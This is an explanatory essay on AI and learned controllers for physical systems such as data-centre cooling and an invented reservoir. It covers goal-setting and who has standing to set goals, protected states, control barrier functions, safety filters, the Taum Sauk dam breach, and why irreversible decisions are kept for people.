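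Luo and colleagues report an improvement that shows how literally a controller applies a limit. The water supply had to stay at or below 45°F, as measured by a master sensor. A sensor inside one chiller read two degrees higher than the master, so the controller learned to set that chiller to 47°F, which brought the master reading to exactly 45. This saved energy without breaking the rule. But if the master sensor had been reading too low, the same behaviour would have kept the reading within the limit while the water was too warm, just as the nitroglycerin worker got an acceptable reading by cooling his thermometer under the tap.

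### Google's cooling controller

Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built the best-known learning controller for a physical environment, which cools data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system as of August 2018. A 2016 version only made recommendations. Operators learned from them, for instance to spread the cooling load over more machines, but found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether the system could achieve similar savings by itself.

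Every five minutes, the 2018 version collected readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. Its objective was to minimise energy use within a set of safety constraints. It sent the best actions back to the data centre, where the local control system checked them and carried them out.

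Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

1. The controller estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
2. Two separate layers check each action against constraints before it takes effect.
3. The cloud system and the physical plant stay in constant communication.
4. Continuous monitoring looks for violations of the safety constraints.
5. If the controller does violate them, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state.
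6. The transfer is smooth, to avoid sudden changes in the cooling.
7. Conventional rules stand ready as a backup.
8. A human override is always available and takes precedence over the AI.

The data-centre operators wrote the list of constraints that the cloud controller used, and the local system had its own list. Checking against both lists helps catch a faulty calculation or a corrupted message, but a harm that neither list mentions would pass both checks. Of the eight mechanisms, the human override is the main protection against an unlisted harm, and it works only if somebody notices the harm. Google also limited the controller to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

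Even so, the reported savings in energy per unit of cooling were large, rising from about 12 per cent at the start to around 30 per cent after nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to data, since the number of training examples grew over the same period from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, was amazed that the system had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Nobody had instructed it to do this. It found the method through the same kind of search that produces the swinging river, and the result was welcome because colder water harmed nothing the operators cared about.

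### Later trials and doubts about the savings

Google's 30 per cent figure comes from comparing the same data centres with their own past performance. Luo and colleagues, most of them from DeepMind and Google, ran a stricter test with the building-controls company Trane. One site was a cooling plant for several university buildings, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the researchers alternated daily between the learning controller and Trane's conventional one. Engineers had tuned the conventional controller beforehand, so it was a fairly strong baseline. The researchers discarded data from the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and similar demand for cooling. The learning controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other.

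Luo and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which actions earn the most reward, and they describe the core algorithm as similar to Google's. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, so "learning controller" is the safer name.

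Zhan and colleagues tested their penalty-based controller for 2,000 hours in a large commercial data centre. They report savings of 14 to 21 per cent in the cooling system and no violation of any safety or operating limit. The controller could in theory trade heat for fan power, but this caused no trouble there, presumably because they had set the penalties high enough.

These numbers don't support a ranking of the results. Uptime Intelligence's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always directly comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save. Google's 2016 claim that it cut cooling energy by up to 40 per cent is still the industry's standard reference, although *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted it for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026),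 in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, cite a review in which savings ranged from 5 to 90 per cent for simple rules and from 2 to 89 per cent for machine learning. Of the 28 control studies they examined themselves, 18 relied on simulation alone and only 5 involved physical equipment or a working facility.

None of the 28 counted water. Ullah and colleagues had one person code only the abstracts, so they may have missed some that did. If they are roughly right, the omission matters because many cooling plants remove heat by evaporating water. A controller that minimizes only energy use will use more water whenever that saves electricity, unless someone has limited its water use.

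The most precise doubts about reported savings concern buildings. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, reviewed 80 field papers on commercial buildings and found that 46 had tested a controller in only part of the building. None of those 46 explicitly accounted for heat flowing into the test area from the rest of the building. If a controller lets one room cool down, heat flows in from the rooms next door, and their heating has to replace it.

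A follow-up paper, *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026), simulated a two-storey house in Indiana over a 90-day winter, with an advanced controller on the ground floor and a plain thermostat on the upper one. With a heat pump and prices that varied through the day, the ground floor's heating cost fell by $103, from $350 to $247. The upper floor's cost rose from $731 to $771, so the whole house saved $62, and counting only the ground floor overstated the saving by 65 per cent. With a flat price, the ground floor saved $83 and the whole house saved $29.

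The paper presents this as a measurement problem, but the controller's goal had the same omission. Its objective was the cost of heating the ground floor, and it moved part of that cost upstairs. Under the flat price, it mostly kept the ground floor at the lowest temperature the limits allowed, as one would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. The remedy is to write the objective for the whole house. Writing one for a whole river basin is harder because people often can't agree on its boundary.

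### Who may write the goal

Google could reasonably write most of the goals for cooling its own servers, because it would suffer most of the damage if they overheated. The reservoir's owner, by contrast, gets the revenue from varying the release of water, while the damage falls on the fish and on anyone who fishes for them.

Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022) argue in *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* that setting up such a problem is already an exercise of power. In their example, the designers of a program that sets fishing quotas might describe the sea by a single number, the size of one fish stock, and let the program choose an annual catch that maximises the long-term yield. They could instead describe the stock as part of a wider ecosystem, or let the program close particular areas at particular times. Each version leads to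 different advice and eventually to different conditions in the sea. The designers choose between them before the program begins learning, so a fishing community that sees only the finished quota has missed the most important decision.

Chapman and colleagues concede that this is not unique to reinforcement learning, since people with power have always influenced which environmental problems count. They worry that this influence may pass to software developers and technology companies even while elected officials formally keep the final decision. They recommend consulting the communities that depend on the resource, opening the data and algorithms to the public, and making clear who is responsible. Most of the uses they discuss were proposals in 2022. Rillig, Armitage and colleagues, in *Algorithmically-controlled ecosystems and biodiversity*, think most natural ecosystems are unlikely to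 come under machine control in the foreseeable future, and expect it to happen first on farms and in cities. They also warn that proprietary algorithms trained for other purposes could end up controlling biodiversity.

A market could also set the goal without anyone appearing to choose it. A *biodiversity credit* is a tradable certificate for an improvement in nature that would not otherwise have happened. In *Autonomous biodiversity credits on the horizon?*, Millard, Barzin and colleagues warn of a version in which an AI agent assesses land by satellite and pays the landowner with no person involved. No such credit exists yet, but they identify two schemes, MERIT and GainForest, that appear to combine remote monitoring with automatic payment. In their hypothetical example, someone deliberately inflates the price of a credit for restoring forest, landowners respond by turning farmland into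 forest, and food becomes more expensive. By the time anyone objects, the software may be running on a distributed network of computers that nobody can easily switch off.

That last step is speculative. Millard and colleagues point out that trees grow slowly and that falling food production would make farming more profitable again, both of which would slow the process. The earlier steps do not require runaway software. The credit's designers chose a measure of forest without involving the people who buy bread. One of the paper's three safeguards addresses this directly by having governments regulate outcomes they do not want, such as large uniform plantations. The other two are to keep the developer able to cancel the credit and to put a person somewhere in the chain.

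If every goal favours somebody, one might try to build a machine that has no human goal. *Designing Autonomy* (Cantrell, Martin and Ellis, 2017) explores this as a thought experiment. Its "wildness creator" is a learning system with sensors and machinery that would look after a wild place by strengthening nonhuman influences and "countering all forms of human influence", and would find the best methods by itself. Harvard GSD, the design school where Cantrell then taught, stresses that the three authors do not advocate it as the solution and want to start a discussion.

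The thought experiment is useful mainly because of how it fails. Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Designing Autonomy* (2017), a review of the paper, compares the wildness creator with a driverless car, which has the clear destination and clear rules that the wildness creator lacks. Whether the machine may cull a species that becomes unusually abundant depends on its aim, which could be to save rare species, preserve a particular mix of species or keep the ecosystem useful to people. Choosing between these aims is a matter of values. Aiming for "no human influence" doesn't avoid the choice. If a species is spreading because people have warmed the climate, killing it removes one human influence and adds another. Wildness is also a human aim, and some people, such as those who graze animals on the land, may not share it.

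In *Decision Trees*, an essay in Real Life, Jason Rhys Parry writes that supporters of automated conservation hope to get round political deadlock, but that the programmers could become "de facto ecological sovereigns" who decide which species live. Unlike the board game Go, Parry argues, an ecosystem has no rules that define winning.

### Could AI infer the goals instead?

One objection is that people write goals badly, so they should stop writing them and let AI work out what they want. The evidence above supports this objection. The building managers in Luo and colleagues' paper could recognise a bad situation but could not list bad situations in advance, and a program can learn from that kind of judgement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell survey methods that learn from people's choices between options, from demonstrations and from corrections. A capable AI system could also read every complaint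 that the reservoir's owner has ever received, and might well have noticed that anglers hate sudden changes in flow before anyone thought to write a limit.

In a room with one occupant, inferring the occupant's preferences could replace the written goal almost entirely. No one else's preferences are at stake, and if the system gets them wrong, the occupant can adjust the heating.

The people around the reservoir want incompatible things. Suppose an AI system has inferred all their preferences perfectly. The farmers want the lake at 98 m in early summer, because every metre holds 2 million cubic metres of irrigation water. The town wants it at 96 m, to leave room for storms. If a storm brings in 250 cubic metres a second and the gates release 150, the most the town can take, the lake would reach the crest in about 11 hours from 98 m and about 22 hours from 96 m. The system can calculate exactly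 how each level would affect both sides, but even perfect knowledge of what they want doesn't determine how much irrigation water the farmers should give up for 11 more hours of safety.

A program can weight each group's losses, add them up and choose the level with the smallest total. But the weights then settle the dispute, and they are not facts about what any farmer or townsperson prefers. Whoever sets them needs *standing*, a recognised right to settle the matter for everyone it affects. A water authority might have standing by law, or the town and the farmers might create it by agreement. Modelling their wishes accurately is not enough to give a program standing.

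Even an accurate forecast of a vote lacks the authority of a decision, just as an opinion poll that predicts an election perfectly doesn't put anyone in office. A better argument for inference is that people also have views about how to settle disputes, and AI could infer those too. If nearly everyone in the valley would accept a majority vote, the system could predict the vote and act on it. But the losers of a real vote have had a chance to argue and change minds, and they have a known procedure for trying again. People could choose to let an AI system make the final decision, as the parties to a contract sometimes appoint an arbitrator. The system's authority would then come from their agreement, and they would be wise to keep a way of withdrawing it.

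The fish can't agree to anything, so someone has to speak for them. Parry recalls the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who argued in 1972 that a guardian could speak in court for a stand of trees, since we can be surer that pines want less smog than that a corporation wants to pay a dividend. New Zealand made a river a legal person in 2017. AI could help such a guardian greatly by estimating how fast the flow can change before young fish die. But the guardian is one party to the dispute, along with the farmers, the town and the owner of the turbines, and should not also judge it.

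## Protected states: what the loop must never let happen

Much of what the people around the invented reservoir want is negotiable. The farmers might accept a little less water for a payment, and the owner of the turbines might give up some revenue for a steadier river. But the loop must preserve protected states, such as a dry town, whatever the benefit of giving them up.

A heavy penalty discourages the controller from entering a protected state but does not rule it out. Suppose the designers set a penalty of 10 million euros for flooding the town. A plan with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flood then costs 1,000 euros on average, so the controller will choose it whenever it earns more than 1,000 euros extra. A larger penalty makes the controller more cautious, but it will still accept the risk for enough extra revenue. *Dam Management in the Era of Climate Change* (2025) models a controller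 that maximises hydropower revenue and incurs a penalty if the lake rises above one critical level or falls below the level that tourism needs. If the lake reaches an absolute maximum level, the problem ends and the controller incurs a final penalty. That penalty and the loss of all later revenue strongly discourage the controller from reaching the maximum level, but do not forbid it.

A protected state can't mean zero risk. Seqwater's *Manual of Operational Procedures for Flood Mitigation* (2024), which covers two dams upstream of Brisbane, Australia, estimates that the larger one, Wivenhoe, has about a 1 in 500,000 chance each year of getting enough rain to reach its maximum flood level if the gates work. If all five main gates were stuck, less rain would be enough, and the chance would be about 1 in 20,000. People can decide that such risks are tolerable, but the controller must not be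 able to raise them when electricity is expensive.

A setpoint is a target, and the lake can be a little above or below 98 m all day without harming anyone. An alarm threshold only calls someone's attention to a reading. If an alarm sounds at 99 m and nobody responds, the water keeps rising. A constraint translates a protected state into a limit the controller can apply, but the controller can stay within that limit and still fail to maintain the protected state. Here the protected state is a dry town, and the constraint is a release of at most 150 cubic metres a second, which engineers believe will keep it dry.

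### Safe sets and barrier functions

A lake at 99.9 m that has not yet overflowed will do so in about half an hour, even with the gates fully open, if 300 cubic metres a second are flowing in and the gates can release only 200. The *safe set* contains the conditions from which the controller can still keep every protected state intact. It is often smaller than the set of conditions in which nothing has gone wrong yet, which *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) calls the *allowable set*. One reason for the difference is that machinery has limits. For example, because of the limit on how fast the release may change, a sudden storm could raise the lake by 29 cm before the gates caught up, so the lake is inside the safe set at 99.7 m and outside it at 99.8 m.

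A set of conditions is *control invariant* if, from every condition in it, the controller has at least one permitted action that keeps the next condition in the set. By choosing such an action at each step, the controller can keep the system in the set for ever. In continuous time, this needs checking only at the edge of the set, a result that Ames and colleagues trace to the mathematician Nagumo in the 1940s. For the lake, let h = 100 − level be the margin below the crest. The lake never rises above the crest if h does not fall when it is zero, which means the gates must release at least as much water as flows in when the lake is at the crest.

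That condition leaves everything to the last moment. A *control barrier function* is a margin such as h for which the controller can always obey a rule that applies at every level:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows with h. The lake may rise quickly while the margin is large, but must rise more slowly as the margin shrinks. Ames and colleagues prove that any reasonably smooth controller that obeys the rule keeps the system inside the set. If a disturbance pushes the system out, the rule also drives it back.

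*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a simple version for a controller that acts in steps, in which the margin may shrink by at most a fixed share at each step. If that share is 100 per cent, the rule forbids only crossing the line in the next step, and a smaller share makes it intervene earlier.

### The invented reservoir in a flood

Let the margin below the crest shrink by at most 1 per cent a minute, so that it takes at least 69 minutes to halve. A storm brings in 300 cubic metres a second. If the gates release u, the lake rises by (300 − u) × 60 ÷ 2,000,000 metres in a minute, so the rule is

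(300 − u) × 0.00003 ≤ 0.01 × (100 − level)

which gives u ≥ 300 − 333 × (100 − level).

| Lake level | Rise allowed in the next minute | Least release, cubic metres a second | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.0 m | 1.0 cm | None | The rule changes nothing |
| 99.5 m | 0.5 cm | 133 | The town stays dry |
| 99.55 m | 0.45 cm | 150 | The town is at its limit |
| 99.7 m | 0.3 cm | 200 | The town floods, with the gates fully open |
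| 99.8 m | 0.2 cm | 233 | The gates cannot release this much |

At 99.5 m the release must be at least 133, which the town can withstand. If the controller sets the release at only 40 to save water, the rule raises it to 133, but it would leave a setting of 140 unchanged. Above 99.55 m the release must exceed 150, so protecting the dam and protecting the town start to conflict when the water is still 45 cm below the crest.

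A looser rule would only postpone the conflict. If the margin could shrink by 100 per cent in a minute, the town could stay dry until the water was 4.5 mm below the crest. But the rule covers only the next minute, and the flood lasts for hours. The lake rises as long as more water comes in than goes out, so the controller has to account for how much the lake still has to hold before the flood ends.

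Suppose the flood lasts five hours. If the gates hold the release at 150, the lake gains 2.7 million cubic metres and rises 1.35 m, so it must start at or below 98.65 m. If they may release 200, the lake rises only 0.9 m and can start as high as 99.1 m.

Ames and colleagues give a general form of this calculation. The engineer picks a backup manoeuvre, such as setting the release to 150, and defines h as the smallest margin the lake would reach if the manoeuvre began now. Under mild conditions, this h is a valid barrier function. For the flood, h is 100 − level − 0.27 × (hours of flood remaining). The highest safe level therefore rises as the storm passes, from 98.65 m at the start to 99.19 m with three hours to go.

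Now suppose the lake stands at 98.9 m when the storm begins. The lake is already outside the safe set if the gates may never flood the town, but inside it if the dam takes priority, because the controller can then save the dam by flooding the town somewhat. Holding the release at 150 would keep the town dry if the rain stops within four hours. If the rain lasts all five, the lake reaches the crest and water pours over the dam for most of the last hour, sending 300 cubic metres a second towards the town and perhaps breaking the dam. No equation can determine whether that risk is acceptable, so people have to rank the dam and the town beforehand, and the safe set depends on their ranking.

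### When the limits conflict

Dam operators write such rankings down. Seqwater's 2024 manual puts preventing dam failure first and ending a flood with the water supply full second, above reducing floods downstream and protecting the river environment. According to AWA's *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision* (2021), the manual in use when Brisbane flooded in January 2011 also put the dams first, but it put urban areas second, rural life third and full storage fourth. The two lists differ less in practice than they seem to, because Seqwater also reserves the space above the supply level for floods, but hydraulics determined neither order.

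A written ranking also has to be consistent. *Wivenhoe Dam (Australia, 2011)* describes how the older manual limited the dam's releases in stages. The cap was 1,900 cubic metres a second while the aim was to keep rural bridges open, rose to 3,500 and then 4,000 as the aim shifted to protecting urban areas, and no longer applied once engineers predicted that the lake would pass 74 m. The flowchart for choosing a stage used fixed limits on the river's flow, but a description four pages later added that, in the second stage, the flow should not exceed the peak it would have reached without the dam's releases. On 8 January the dam was already releasing 940 cubic metres a second, and the natural peaks at two places downstream were 530 and 770. Following the description would have meant cutting the release while the lake was rising.

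In its report on the flood, Seqwater said the engineers had skipped that stage. A commission of inquiry disbelieved this and found that the engineers had breached the manual. A later investigation cleared them and blamed the confusion on poor drafting, and the commission's own consultant judged the dam's flood control near optimal. People can skip an instruction that makes no sense in the circumstances, but an automatic controller programmed with that description would have started closing the gates.

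Control engineers distinguish *hard limits*, which a controller may not break, from *soft limits*, which it may break at a penalty. In the cruise control that Ames and colleagues describe, the driver's chosen speed is soft and the distance to the car in front is hard, so the car drops below the chosen speed when it needs to keep its distance.

Hard limits can leave the controller with no permitted action. At 99.6 m in the invented flood, protecting the dam requires a release of at least 167 and protecting the town requires at most 150, so the optimisation program finds no solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study such conflicts between safety limits and the limits of the machinery. For systems with linear equations, they give tests that can certify in advance that the limits are compatible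 throughout a region. A similar check on the reservoir, run on a dry day, would reveal the conflict at 99.55 m while people still have time to discuss it.

The programmers must also decide what the software does when no action satisfies every limit. It can return control to a simpler system, as it did in the cooling trials by Luo and colleagues. It can drop the lowest-ranked limit, then the next, until some action satisfies the rest. Seqwater's engineers do something similar by hand. They simulate releases, and if no plan meets the criteria, the manual directs them to another procedure or strategy. The software can instead look for the action with the least predicted peak harm, as *FAITH* (2026) does for a humanoid robot. This option also requires people to rank harms, because a controller can't compare 10 cm of water in the town with 10 cm over the dam until someone has put both on one scale.

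### Safety filters for learned controllers

A learned controller may propose an action that its designers never expected. A *safety filter* is a separate program that passes safe commands to the machinery and changes unsafe ones. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that the filter does not depend on how the controller works. Engineers can therefore retrain the controller without re-establishing its safety from scratch. The usual filter uses a barrier function and picks the permitted command closest to the one the controller proposed. A *predictive safety filter* plans a short path ahead and checks that it stays within the limits, so engineers do not have to construct a large safe set.

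Computing a safe set is easy for a lake described by one number. The standard exact method divides all possible conditions into a grid, and *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of quantities involved. With ten grid points for each of 20 room temperatures, a building would have a hundred billion billion conditions to check. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the safe set, which weakens the guarantee.

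In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the learned filters succeeded in over 90 per cent of runs in the conditions they had trained for, compared with 58.5 per cent for a hand-tuned barrier. On a real robot, however, their barrier value briefly fell below zero, and only an extra physical margin prevented a collision. FAITH ran on a humanoid robot with 29 joints, but its learned version has no formal guarantee, and the hardware demonstrations produced no safety statistics.

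*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee. Its filter tracks its errors and becomes more cautious after making them. In simulations, it broke safety limits less often than a filter with a fixed threshold. The guarantee is that, in the long run, the filter misjudges its own uncertainty no more often than a rate the user chooses. At a rate of 1 per cent and one decision a minute, that allows about 14 misjudgements a day. Most might be harmless, but the guarantee doesn't rule out one when the lake is almost full.

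A filter can also keep a system safe but prevent it from reaching its goal. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) shows simulated systems that avoided every obstacle but often stopped at the edge of one. Training the controller and the filter together reduced this problem.

Even a filter with an exact formula depends on its assumptions. *Physical AI* says it needs recent measurements with justified error bounds, a correction that the machinery can carry out, and a fallback if the calculation fails. Proofs for continuous time do not automatically cover a controller that acts once a minute or receives its data late. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, under disturbances, the guarantee covers only a relaxed version of the original set. The practical answer is to set the filter's limit some way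 inside the true one.

These recent tests mostly involved robots and vehicles, many of them simulated, so they provide little evidence about rivers. For the reservoir, a filter based on the water-balance formula looks like the better choice, even if the controller above it is a neural network, because the physics is simple and operators can't repeatedly let a dam overflow to collect training data.

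### The Taum Sauk failure

None of this helps if the measurement is wrong. At the Taum Sauk plant in Missouri, pumps lift water to a lake on a flattened mountain top, and the water later runs back down through turbines. In 2005 the upper lake had no spillway, so the only protection against overfilling it was to stop the pumps in time. Two investigations reconstructed how the lake overflowed and its embankment broke on 14 December that year: *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by staff of FERC, the US energy regulator, and *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (2006), by Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, an independent panel that FERC appointed.

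In 2004 the owner, AmerenUE, had lined the lake with a membrane and replaced its instruments. The new level sensors hung in pipes near the bottom and measured the pressure of the water above them. Plates and cables held the pipes in place, because bolting them to the concrete would have pierced the lining. The fastenings failed and the pipes bowed sideways, probably because of currents from the pumps. This raised the sensors by about 4 feet, leaving less water above them, so the displayed level was about 4 feet too low.

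One warning came on 25 September 2005, when wind drove waves over the wall. Two days later, employees found the water within four inches of the top, removed one of the three sensors from the average and added 0.4 feet to the reading. In early October they saw the bowed pipes and lowered the automatic stop by 2 feet "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls", in the words of an internal email. They put off the repair until spring, and staff checked the level by eye once a week.

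Two backup probes were supposed to stop the pumps on contact with water. Someone had raised them, apparently to avoid false trips, and the panel found no record of why or when they reached their final height. The wall had settled unevenly, and 33 of its sections were lower than the upper probe. Programmers had also changed the logic from requiring either probe to be wet to requiring both to stay wet for 60 seconds.

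| Taum Sauk | Height relative to the lowest point of the wall |
|---|---|
| Automatic stop for the last pump | 3.0 feet below |
| Displayed level when the last pump stopped | 3.3 feet below |
| Estimated true level at that time | About 0.7 feet above |
| Backup probes as first installed | 1.0 and 0.8 feet below |
| Backup probes after the failure | 0.4 and 0.7 feet above |

Late on 13 December, both pumps ran for 20 minutes while the displayed level rose by about 1 foot, when it should have risen by nearly 3. The computer stored these readings, but nobody had programmed it to raise an alarm when a reading made no sense. At 4:39 a.m. the controller stopped the first pump. At 5:15 an operator in a distant control room stopped the second, following instructions to stop it just short of the automatic limit. By then water was running over the wall and eroding the rock beneath it, and the dam broke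 at about that time. The lake emptied in 25 minutes. Courthouse News reports that the flood washed away a park caretaker's house and injured the family of five, but killed nobody.

A limit works only when the measurements are correct, so a barrier function that used those readings would have calculated a margin of 3 feet and allowed the pumping. The operator saw the same number, so the power to intervene didn't help either.

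A second measurement that could not fail in the same way would have helped. On the morning of 13 December, a pressure gauge at the power station showed a lake level 4.2 feet higher than the lake's own sensors did. A program that compared the two readings, or compared the rise in level with the volume pumped, could have exposed the error. Restoring the backup's logic so that either probe could stop the pumps would have helped less. FERC calculated that, with a 10-second delay, the lower probe would have kept about 3.6 inches of water from going over, but some would already have gone over.

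Hendron and colleagues call the lack of a spillway a "most important root cause". A spillway large enough to carry the flow of both pumps would have prevented the failure whatever the sensors read. They also note that Cabin Creek, a similar dam in Colorado, overflowed after too much pumping but survived, largely because its rock was cleaner and well compacted. Where people can build the protection into the structure, the protected state no longer depends on a sensor or a program.

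### States that are hard to measure or list

Taum Sauk's protected state was easy to define, but "living fish" is harder because no sensor measures it every minute. The reservoir's controller uses a minimum flow of 10 cubic metres a second instead. *Towards Control of Dam and Reservoir Systems with Forward-Backward Stochastic Differential Equations* (2021) collects findings that show what such a number leaves out. Dams strongly affect the temperature of the river below them, which determines the quality of the habitat. In China's Three Gorges Reservoir, carp need high water to sustain their numbers, while people prefer it low. Rapid changes of level kill some species in a reservoir and help others, so people who want to protect the fish must still decide which species take priority.

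The loop can enforce a minimum flow, but someone must still check at the river whether the fish are alive. If surveys happen once a year, the controller could keep the flow above the minimum for a year while the fish die. A generous margin above the minimum is the obvious precaution, but it requires more water.

States that nobody thought to list are even harder to guard against. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) defines safety only with respect to a set that the user has chosen. A perfect barrier for the lake's level doesn't prevent the sudden swings in flow that strand young fish. One partial defence is to keep the loop within conditions that have already occurred there, much as Google gave its cooling controller a narrower range than it could have used. If the river has never risen by more than a certain amount in an hour, a limit at that rate protects whatever depends on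 slow changes, including things nobody has named. The limit also rules out any improvements outside that range, which seems acceptable where a loss would be permanent, but less so in an office building.

Past experience is a weaker guide when the climate changes. *Optimal management of pumped hydroelectric production with state constrained optimal control* (2019) gives an example in which climate change raises the peak inflow to a dam from 1.5 units to 2.5, above the maximum outflow of 2. The dam can no longer handle every inflow from every level, and its engineers must recompute the region from which they can control it. In the invented reservoir, if the same storm lasts six hours instead of five, the highest safe starting level drops from 98.65 m to 98.38 m with the town protected, and from 99.1 m to 98.92 m with the gates fully open, so a controller still using the old limits would report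 some unsafe levels as safe.

Drought has the opposite effect. If the inflow falls to 5 cubic metres a second and the fish need 10, the lake drops 22 cm a day, and eventually no rule can protect both the fish and the water supply. Brazil's water agency has planned for this on the São Francisco river. According to *Impact of environmental constraints in hydrothermal energy planning* (2023), the required minimum outflow from one reservoir is either 100 or 150 cubic metres a second, depending on how full the reservoir is. This at least decides in advance what will be sacrificed. But a flow that was enough in a cool river may not be enough in a warm one, so people have to keep revising the numbers even when the protected state stays the same. The first flood manual for Wivenhoe and Somerset dates from 1968 and was not revised until 1992. By November 2024 it had reached Revision 18.

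## Irreversible decisions kept for people

Seqwater could correct a poor rule in the next edition of its flood manual because the dam and the river were still there to protect. Some decisions can't be corrected this way. If a controller drains a wetland or lets the last fish of a population die, a better rule next year won't bring them back. That is a reason to keep such decisions with people even where an environmental loop handles everything else.

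### What makes a decision irreversible

Whether people can undo a decision in time and at acceptable cost depends partly on what they want back. Lowering the invented reservoir by a metre sends 2 million cubic metres of water to the sea, and nobody will recover that water. But if people only want the level back, the normal inflow refills the lake in about 18.5 hours, even with 10 cubic metres a second still released for the fish. Cost matters too, as it does in research on AI agents, the programs that carry out tasks with software tools. *Can You Undo It?* and similar work has had to define irreversibility for actions on computers, and *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if no compensation exists "or its cost is prohibitive".

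Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever made the change must be able to reverse it without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The conditions were meant for files and databases, but they also apply to a wetland. People would need to know what lived there and have the water and plants to put back, and nobody could have built on the dry land. That last condition is easy to forget. In the paper's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased legitimate edits made since, and reflooding a wetland would likewise destroy a farm set up after it was drained.

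Irreversibility is separate from severity, which is how bad the loss is. The Iberian blackout was severe, but power came back within a day. Deleting yesterday's temperature readings is irreversible and hardly matters. Irreversibility is also separate from speed, since a flood can do irreversible damage in minutes and a drainage scheme can do it over years.

| Example | What undoing it takes | What stays lost | Irreversible? |
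|---|---|---|---|
| A room overheats to 30°C | An open window and an hour | Nothing | No |
| A drainage scheme dries out a wetland | Decades and a lot of money | Some species, and peat that took centuries to form | Largely |
| A local fish population dies out | Restocking, if the species survives elsewhere | Whatever was particular to that population | Yes, and completely if it was the last one |
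| A flood release reaches the town | Months of repairs | Anyone who drowned | Partly |

Many decisions are neither fully reversible nor fully irreversible. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, notes that a forest cleared for farming may grow back and look much the same, but with a different ecology. Decisions are worth keeping for people when their effects are both severe and hard to undo, because a rule that covered every irreversible effect would require a person's approval each time a reservoir released water.

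### The value of waiting

Economists have worked out how much caution irreversibility justifies. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, introduced the idea that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out the value of keeping a natural asset so that people can decide later, when they know more.

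Suppose that draining a wetland gains 10, in any unit. There is a 30 per cent chance that the wetland will prove to be worth 30 if it stays wet, perhaps because it protects a town from floods. Otherwise it is worth nothing. Draining it now is worth

10 − 0.3 × 30 = 1

This is positive, so an ordinary analysis would recommend draining. Now suppose that a study could settle what the wetland is worth, but that the delay would cost 2, which leaves a gain of 8 from draining. If the study finds that the wetland is valuable, people keep it and forgo the gain. If it finds the opposite, which has a 70 per cent chance, they drain the wetland and gain 8. Waiting is therefore worth

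0.7 × (10 − 2) = 5.6

Waiting stays better as long as 0.7 × (10 − delay cost) is more than 1, which holds until the delay costs about 8.6.

Waiting is better only if people learn something in the meantime. If nobody does the study, draining after the delay is worth 8 − 9 = −1, so people would leave the wetland alone and get 0. They would have done better to drain it at once. An imperfect study gives a result between those of no study and a perfect one.

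| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Drain now | 1 |
| Wait for a study that settles the question | 5.6 |
| Wait for a study that is right 80 per cent of the time | 3.2 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 |

With these numbers, a study needs to be right only about 62 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true, to justify the delay.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, derives the general rule that acting now is best only if its net present value exceeds the *quasi-option value* plus the *simple option value*. The quasi-option value is what people gain by learning while they wait, and the simple option value is what they gain from being able to act later even if they learn nothing. For the wetland, the net present value is 1, the quasi-option value is 5.6 and the simple option value is zero, so waiting is better. The rule applies even to people who don't dislike risk, because it compares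 only average outcomes.

In practice, the rule does not always settle the decision. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rica's tropical forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to shift benefits from one period to another. Money can be impossible to recover too. A town that pays for flood walls while it studies the wetland can't get the money back if the study shows that the wetland would have protected it.

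### Why people should make these decisions

A computer could do all of that arithmetic, and a controller could follow Traeger's rule on when to wait, so the case for giving the decision to people needs further premises.

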